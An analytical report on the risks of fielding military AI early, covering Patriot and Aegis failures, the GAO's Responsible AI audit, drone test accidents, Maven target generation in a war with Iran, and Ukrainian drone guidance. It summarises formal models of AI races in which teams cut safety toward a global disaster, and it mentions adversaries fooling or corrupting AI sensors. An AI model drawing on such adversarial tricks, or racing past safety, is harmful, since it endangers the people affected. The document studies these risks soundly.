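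The Army's record with Patriot suggests that pessimistic figures are sometimes realistic. Hawley partly blames program offices that judge progress mainly by schedule and funding, which rarely leaves time or money to redesign a system after testers find a fault. A policy of fielding early and fixing later therefore needs money set aside for redesign.

Early fielding is also more useful when a weapon is used often. Ukrainian units fly and lose small drones every day, while the air defense in the second case above faces one missile every two months.

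A force can learn some of what early fielding would teach it before it lets the system fire. It can run the software on live air traffic with the launchers disarmed and count how often the system would have shot at a friendly aircraft. If the system tracked about 20,000 flights a month and wrongly chose to fire at one in 20,000, the force would see about one such mistake a month, and nobody would die.

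Showing that a system is good enough takes much longer. The break-even rate in that case is one wrongful shot in 200,000 flights. To be 95 percent confident that a system does better, the force would need about 600,000 flights without a wrongful shot, or two and a half years of traffic. The trial would also not test whether the system can hit a missile.

Hawley's advice on trust supports fielding in stages. He wants crews to build trust in small steps, as they learn from experience when the system is right and when they need to check it, and he says this trust is "always … situation-specific". If a battery has proved reliable against ballistic missiles, its crew does not yet have the same reason to trust it when it identifies a target as an anti-radiation missile. Commanders could therefore add one type of target at a time to those the battery is allowed to fire on. This would be slower than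 turning everything on at once but much faster than waiting for a finished system.

### Accidents that testing cannot remove

According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, some failures may survive any amount of testing. Perrow argued that in a complex system whose parts are tightly coupled, so that one step triggers the next before anyone can intervene, small faults that are harmless separately will eventually combine into a disaster.

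The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown fits this description. The pilot died only because a false or misread track coincided with a battery in automatic mode and an order to ready the launchers.

Testers can't try every combination of a system's parts. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while one with 40 parts has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Testers can check every part and perhaps most pairs, but they will miss many larger combinations. New safeguards also add parts, as the Patriot commanders found when they put their launchers on standby.

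If Perrow is right, delay and testing make such accidents rarer but can't eliminate them, so a force that waits for a version without errors will wait forever. But if the errors that remain after thorough testing still do more harm than the system prevents, the force should never field it in that role. It should instead restrict what the system may do or loosen the coupling, for instance by making crews wait before they fire on aircraft that have strayed off course.

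Normal accident theory does not give the frequency of accidents, which the break-even condition requires. An inevitable accident may still happen only once in a century. The theory is also a poor excuse for known defects. Even if the Patriot shootdowns were normal accidents, as Hawley believes, his 1992 paper had warned of that kind of failure, so the Army could have prevented much of what went wrong.

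### When competition makes actors cut safety

The break-even condition also leaves out what a rival is doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

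Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1.

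| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 0% | 50% |
| Two teams, all capabilities known | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 60% | 80% |
| Five teams, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% |

In this model, teams cut safety most when there are many of them, they are hostile to one another, and skill matters less than taking risks. They usually cut it further when they have more information, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

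In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a competition between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can field the most capable version it knows how to build, field a weaker and safer version, or wait. The more capable version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

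A close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a fair chance will gamble on immature technology. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance at lower risk. A state that is far behind tends to give up.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always field their most capable version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits and the laggard does not compete unless it catches up. Lowering the chance per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Kane and Chaudhry expect good testing to speed up adoption, and they may be right. But a partly tested system that commanders use more boldly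 could cause more accidents than an untested one they keep in storage.

The model assumes that a state learns as fast by waiting as by fielding, which leaves out one of the main arguments for speed. It also assumes that the first success ends the competition. Fielding an air defense or a targeting aid seldom decides a war, so the pressure to be first should be weaker than in the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

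### When the hasty side bears the loss

The disasters in these models mostly harm everyone, like an accidental nuclear war. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe the problem in *The IAEA Solution* as one of private benefits and "broadly distributed risks". By contrast, an army that rushes a faulty air defense into service mostly loses its own and its allies' aircraft, although Flight 655 was an exception. A state that bears the losses itself should be less willing to rush.

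A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of how much more careful a team becomes when it bears its own losses. Suppose a disaster harms only the team that causes it and leaves its rivals as well off as if they had won. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = (1 + *μ*/*n*)/(1 + *e*). With *μ* = 1 and the highest enmity, the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 25 percent for two teams and from 80 to 40 percent for five. Teams still cut safety because they fear a rival's success.

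Stafford and colleagues reach a similar result. Both of their main findings still hold when they change their model so that a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Their example is American military aviation in the Second World War, when the services adopted new aircraft quickly and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Almost all of that harm fell on the United States itself. Adopting the aircraft quickly may still have been the right choice, since slower modernization could have led to more deaths in combat.

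Leaders may also rush because they misjudge the enemy. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an actor that overestimates a rival's technology may put too much into capability and too little into safety. They illustrate such dynamics with the race for the atomic bomb, in which American physicists feared a German bomb. Better intelligence would reassure a state that had overestimated its rival, although more information usually raises the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

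The people who decide to rush a weapon into service are also seldom the ones it kills. A state bears the loss when its battery shoots down its own pilot, but the office that bought the battery may have met its deadline and its budget. That office would also do well on Hegseth's metrics of deployment velocity and cycle time. The loss is nearly as external to the office as a shared disaster is to a state in the models.

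### Armored trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan

The same separation can make an institution too slow. In 2007 the Pentagon began rushing Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs) to Iraq and Afghanistan. These are heavy armored trucks that protect their crews from roadside bombs. The program is a useful test of the break-even condition because it involved no automation.

Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, Sullivan's (2009) testimony to Congress for the GAO. The Marine Corps first offered them Humvees with extra armor, and signed the first MRAP contract 21 months after the request. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had known about both the bombs and MRAPs before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but had resisted urgent requests for the vehicles.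 Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marines, claimed that 700 American troops had died needlessly.

The Pentagon then moved very fast by buying only proven technology, keeping requirements to a minimum and ordering thousands of trucks before operational testing began. By July 2009 it had fielded 13,848. It later had to fix problems with reliability, mobility and safety, but Sullivan judged the results "very good overall".

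The number of lives the trucks saved is much less certain. In 2011 the Pentagon estimated as many as 40,000, almost seven times the number of American troops who had died in both wars. A year later, a senior official said this estimate was too high, and new data put the number at more than 2,000 in Afghanistan, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. Robert Gates, the defense secretary who had made the program a priority, replied that nobody could determine the number, but that it was certainly in the thousands.

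The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan doubted that the heaviest trucks had saved many lives. Their 2011 paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, compared monthly deaths in 424 Army units as the units changed vehicles. The Pentagon made them disguise the vehicles' names, but in a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in *The MRAP*, they name the MRAP as an example of the heavy type.

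| Change of vehicle in infantry units | Price per vehicle | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Light to medium armor | $50,000 to $170,000 | $1.1 million to $24.6 million |
| Medium to heavy armor | $170,000 to $600,000 | $15.8 million or more, or no lives saved |

The study treated $7.5 million per life saved as the limit for a worthwhile purchase. Its preferred estimates put the cost of the medium vehicles below that limit. The heavy vehicles did not meet the limit in any of the seven versions of the infantry analysis, and in three of those versions deaths were higher with heavy vehicles than with medium ones.

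Gayl objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan should have studied the attacks one by one, since people in heavy trucks were more likely to survive a bomb. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), they accept that the heavy trucks protected people better in an explosion, but argue that counting deaths per attack ignores changes in behavior. Insurgents may have switched to attacking soldiers on foot, and troops with safer trucks may have taken more risks. They also concede that their vehicle data missed some early deliveries, though probably too few to change the result.

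Their method is better for measuring the total effect, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, and they left out any effect on mission success. Their data also cover only one of the two wars, so their results don't directly contradict the Pentagon's figure for Afghanistan.

Timing explains much of the poor result. Casualties in the data peaked in month 38, and the Army recorded its first heavy vehicles only after month 42. The average medium vehicle was in a unit that had casualties on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 days for the average heavy one. Rohlfs and Sullivan roughly estimate that in a period of typical fighting, the heavy trucks would have saved infantry lives at a cost of $1.4 million to $4.1 million each. By the critics' own figures, the trucks would probably have been worth the money if they had arrived earlier. In the break-even condition,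 *B* was large during the years of delay but had become small by the time the Pentagon hurried.

This is good evidence for fielding quickly during a war, but an armored truck is an easy case. It can roll over or get stuck, and some crews reportedly avoided certain dirt roads and bridges because of its weight, but it can't mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. So *L* was small, and nobody had much reason to withdraw the trucks.

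The order of the tests is easier to copy. The Pentagon first checked whether each model protected its crew, and left longer endurance runs and tests of protection against lightning and chemical weapons until later. Similarly, before fielding an air defense system that operates among friendly aircraft, testers would measure how often it fires at the wrong target, and leave less dangerous faults until afterwards.

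## Audits, test results and first combat uses of military AI

To compare early with late fielding, a force needs to know each system's failure rate, and almost nobody outside the Pentagon has those rates for its current AI. The available evidence includes reviews by Congress's auditors of how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects, press reports of several failed tests, and the use of AI in combat in Iran and Ukraine. These are evidence of different things, since a well-supervised project can still produce an unreliable model, and a boat that fails in a test may work well a year later.

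### Ten projects out of 378

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that the department also expects this approach to speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry expect good testing to have the same effect.

In 2021 the deputy defense secretary set out six Responsible AI tenets, which encourage verification, real-time monitoring and department-wide oversight, among other things. GAO asked officials in ten parts of the Defense Department, including all five military services, about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically and AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI projects.

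| Answer | Officials, out of 10 | Plausible share of all projects if the ten were a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26 to 88% |
| No requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12 to 74% |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 | 7 to 65% |

The 95 percent confidence intervals in the last column show that ten answers would reveal little even if they came from a random sample. GAO does not claim that its sample is random, and it warns against generalizing from the results.

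The six officials who had identified risks may have done their jobs better than the four who had not. Almost any military system carries some risk in use, so a team that has found none may not have looked hard enough. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because a force that fields systems early and fixes them later depends on someone noticing the faults. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that some of the projects were at an early stage. She also said that the tenets come from a memo and are not formal instructions.

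The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It ended about five months before Hegseth signed his AI strategy, so the answers describe the oversight the department had when he decided to speed up and cannot show that the strategy weakened it.

All ten answers also came from people who worked on the projects, and they concern oversight rather than performance. An official might have ignored the tenets but tested the software thoroughly, or set up every recommended committee for a model that is often wrong. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether any of the ten systems would help or hurt a unit in combat.

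GAO drew its findings about staff and unfinished work from the department's own records and officials. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department authorized ten positions for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI.

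During that gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, adds two complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps said it could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said vendors of proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Both problems would make it harder for testers to find a model's failure modes, particularly in intelligence and targeting systems, which often run on classified networks.

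The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication, but officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

The Pentagon's operational testing office has lost staff too. Cuts in May 2025 removed nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry give a lower figure of about half the staff, probably because they leave out contractors, who made up a large part of the office.

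The vacancies and cuts make premature fielding more likely because fewer people are looking for faults before troops depend on a system. They are not evidence that any particular system is faulty.

### Drone boats and a brush fire

Several American autonomous systems failed publicly reported tests in 2025. In May the Navy tested drone boats off California that ran on software from Anduril, a defense technology company. More than a dozen of them stopped carrying out commands and sat idle. The Wall Street Journal reported the failure in November and wrote that sailors had warned of safety violations and a possible loss of life.

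In August, Reuters reported two more accidents. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California, and a second one hit it, rode over its deck and landed back in the sea. Reuters traced the accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

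Also that year, a test of Anduril's Anvil system, which knocks down drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and a ground test damaged the engine of the company's Fury uncrewed jet. The engine problem was mechanical, so it has little bearing on automation.

Anduril replied that such failures are normal in weapons development, that tests exist to find faults, and that none of these pointed to a fundamental flaw. The reply is mostly fair. Nobody died, and the Navy learned that the boats could stall before it had to rely on them in a war. A program that never fails a test may have tests that are too easy, like the Aegis sea trials in which crews could work out when a threat would come. The reports also don't give the number of successful runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

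But the defense covers only faults that someone finds and fixes before fielding. The Journal also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Soldiers were by then finding the faults at the front. This also happened with the Switchblade, an American drone that flies into its target. Steckler writes that its initial tests had not prepared it for the jamming in Ukraine, and it underperformed there.

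Long testing does not guarantee a good result either. Northrop Grumman's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew a year after the Navy ordered it. The Navy then took six years to clear it for operations, grounded it for months after a series of accidents in 2020, and decided to give it up in 2024.

THAAD, an American missile defense system, suggests that haste can cause delay. Lockheed began testing it in 1995, three years after getting the contract, and the system repeatedly failed its tests. The company later told Congress that it had rushed development and that its quality control had been poor. The Army did not field the system until 2008. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Those shares are large enough to explain why program managers want to cut testing, but developing a system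 twice would cost more.

### A missed deadline

Hegseth set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of his pace-setting projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed it and said nothing about the projects' status.

On 25 June the department announced Agent Network, the second of the seven projects, and said that the work would begin with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes testing and operational evaluation as still to come, so the announcement does not show that the project works.

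The department has been much faster to give its staff access to models. On 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An office can sign a contract and switch on a model in weeks, but turning the model into a tool that a headquarters can use in battle takes longer.

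An earlier program, Replicator, fell short for reasons that had little to do with testing. The Biden administration launched it in 2023, promising thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who had worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Replicator had no budget of its own, so the services made it use their existing contracts, and two offices shared responsibility for buying the Switchblade.

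LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, better supports the case for speed. Its small manufacturer won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone against Iran less than a year later. The engineers had copied the Iranian Shahed, a simple design already well proven in combat. The Pentagon bought LUCAS through a program begun in 2022, so LUCAS is evidence for fast procurement in general but not for Hegseth's strategy.

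The missed deadline is almost no evidence for the erosion claim, because a system that nobody has fielded can't fail in service. But it weakens the promise that removing barriers will quickly produce working weapons. If contracts and integration cause most of the delay, waiving tests will save little time and may let more faults through.

### A thousand targets in a day

The largest known combat use of the new models was in the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon's Maven project, which began in 2017, uses AI to find and identify objects in images and video. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the operational tempo was more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces made 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340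 a day. According to a book on the project, Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

These figures measure output. They do not show how many targets were correct, or how many mattered to the outcome of the war.

Generating many targets also makes them harder to check. Suppose a team needs 30 minutes to confirm that a target is correctly identified. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would take about 21 teams working around the clock, and checking 5,000 would take about 104. With only 21 teams for 5,000 targets, each target would get about six minutes. Humans would still approve each target, but they would catch fewer mistakes. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

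AI might also reduce the time needed for a good check. If software gathered the latest images of a site and marked what had changed since the last review, six minutes might be enough. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without Maven, so it could either improve or reduce accuracy.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to an Iranian naval base.

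In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers had apparently prepared it with outdated intelligence that still showed the school building as part of the base. Officials told the newspaper that ordinary human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

Investigators have not publicly established whether AI had any part in the strike. It is unclear whether Maven or Claude proposed the building or moved it up the list, whether anyone compared the old entry with recent images, and how long the reviewers had. Critics who cite Minab as an AI failure are going beyond the evidence, as many people did when they blamed a Patriot for the loss of the F-15Es over Kuwait. But a preliminary inquiry doesn't rule AI out either.

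If the outdated entry was the cause, automation could still have made the mistake more likely. Suppose one entry in 1,000 in a target database is badly out of date. A force that strikes 13 sites will probably hit none of the bad ones, while a force that strikes 13,000 within weeks will hit about 13 unless someone catches the errors. The error rate is the same, but the faster force has less time to learn from its first mistake. Keeping the database current would prevent these mistakes at any speed.

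The United States killed foreign civilians at the school in Minab, as it did on Iran Air Flight 655. Whether the mistake at Minab came from software or from an old file makes no difference to the people in the school. In both cases the United States lost no combat power, so the military harm was mostly political, which matters for the erosion claim.

### AI guidance for drones in Ukraine

The best figures in favor of fielding military AI fast come from small attack drones in Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot during the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target, and software on the drone keeps steering toward it if the link fails. According to Steckler, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching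 their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. The table uses the midpoint of each range and an assumed cost of $500 for the drone itself.

| | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each drone | $500 | $800 |
| Share that reaches the target | 15% | 75% |
| Drones sent for each one that arrives | 6.7 | 1.3 |
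| Cost of each arrival | $3,333 | $1,067 |

A strike that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the precision of these strikes remains low. On these numbers, the module would still pay for itself even if a strike that arrived with AI guidance were only a third as likely to do the intended damage as one that arrived without it. The ranges are rough, and units that got the modules first may also have had better crews or faced less jamming, but only a very large bias could fully account for a fivefold increase.

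Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also make interceptors and attack drones for Ukraine. Steckler reports that these products, which the companies developed and tested on the battlefield, have flown thousands of missions. A mission count doesn't measure how often the interceptors hit their targets, so the evidence for AI-guided interceptors is weaker than the evidence for terminal guidance.

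Ukraine made these gains under an approach much like the one Hegseth wants. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Units fly about 9,000 drones a day, so they learn quickly whether a new version works.

Mistakes under these conditions usually do little harm, because most of the drones cost less than $1,000, a person chooses the target, and a drone that loses its way usually crashes. The software mainly reduces errors of omission and adds few opportunities to attack the wrong thing. Each system still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the fully autonomous systems available. The Ukrainian record therefore strongly supports fielding guidance aids fast, but it gives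 much weaker support for quickly fielding software that chooses what to attack.

### Drones the Army left behind

Ukrainian soldiers abandon a bad system within days, while the US Army spent about a decade on a drone that some of its units avoided. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with the RQ-7 Shadow, an older reconnaissance drone that had served infantry units well. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Busy pilots had little attention for its technical problems. Some units went to war without their Shadows because they had more reliable alternatives.

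This is a case of the bypassing Kane and Chaudhry predict. It also shows how the practice can stay hidden from leaders. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly because of its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the end of the program. Officers who reported success won promotion, and junior leaders had few ways to pass on complaints.

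The harm was mostly wasted money and time, since the units could use other aircraft. That fits the earlier calculation for an operator who ignores a bad aid. The Shadow was also a poor choice for its role rather than an unpredictable AI system, so the case is better evidence about the Army than about learned models. But Hegseth's metrics include usage, and a unit that knows this may log on to a tool every day without relying on it. Commanders would learn more from anonymous reports of each time a crew switched a tool off and why.

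### Fixed rules and learned models

Some lessons from Patriot and Aegis are about people, so they also apply to learned models. Crews followed a recommendation without checking it, engineers found faults and did not tell the crews, and commanders added safeguards that nobody had rehearsed. A new kind of software does not stop these failures, and the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division make them harder to prevent.

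The older systems were also opaque to their operators, even though they followed fixed rules. The Patriot crew at Dhahran could not see the clock error, and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did not know how broadly the programmers had defined an anti-radiation missile.

The difference between fixed rules and learned models matters more to the engineers who repair faults. Patriot's engineers corrected the clock error in five days without changing how the system classified aircraft. Engineers can't usually correct a learned model by changing one line. They have to retrain it, which can alter behavior that was fine before. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in which self-driving cars trained on crash data began to swerve so hard that they crashed more often. After even a quick fix to a learned model, engineers therefore need to retest everything else it does.

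Replacing models often creates a similar problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. To be 95 percent confident that a model makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Testing that many within the 30 days that Hegseth allows means running about 100 cases a day. This is easier with software than with missiles, because a computer can run a new model on thousands of recorded cases overnight if someone has already established the right answers.

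Testing officers together with the model is slower than testing the model alone. An exercise in which 20 officers each judge 50 targets yields only 1,000 cases, and the officers need time to learn the tool first. Thirty days may be enough to measure a model's errors on known problems, but is probably too short to find out how a headquarters will use the model under pressure.

Enemies will also try to create problems that are not in the recordings. American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable decoys and fake bunkers, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Decoys also fool people and fixed rules, but if many units use the same model, a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them until the vendor changes the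 model. When two headquarters check a target with the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as it was for the two Patriot batteries near Karbala.

Public tests give only a rough idea of how reliable the newest models are. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures come from an April 2025 paper and cover models several generations older than the ones the Pentagon now uses.

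METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, and 80 percent of those that take about 27 minutes. By May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

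Raising Opus 4.5's success rate from 50 to 80 percent meant making the task about eleven times shorter. If the curve METR fits to its results held up to 99 percent, the task length would fall to about seven seconds. That extrapolation goes far beyond what the data can support, and newer models would do better, but it shows why a model that impresses people on long tasks may still be unreliable on short ones.

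METR's tasks are also mostly programming, where an engineer can run the code, see that it fails and try again. An analyst who uses a model to draft a supply plan can often do the same, but an officer who approves a strike cannot. A success rate that is excellent for supply plans may therefore be far too low for target lists.
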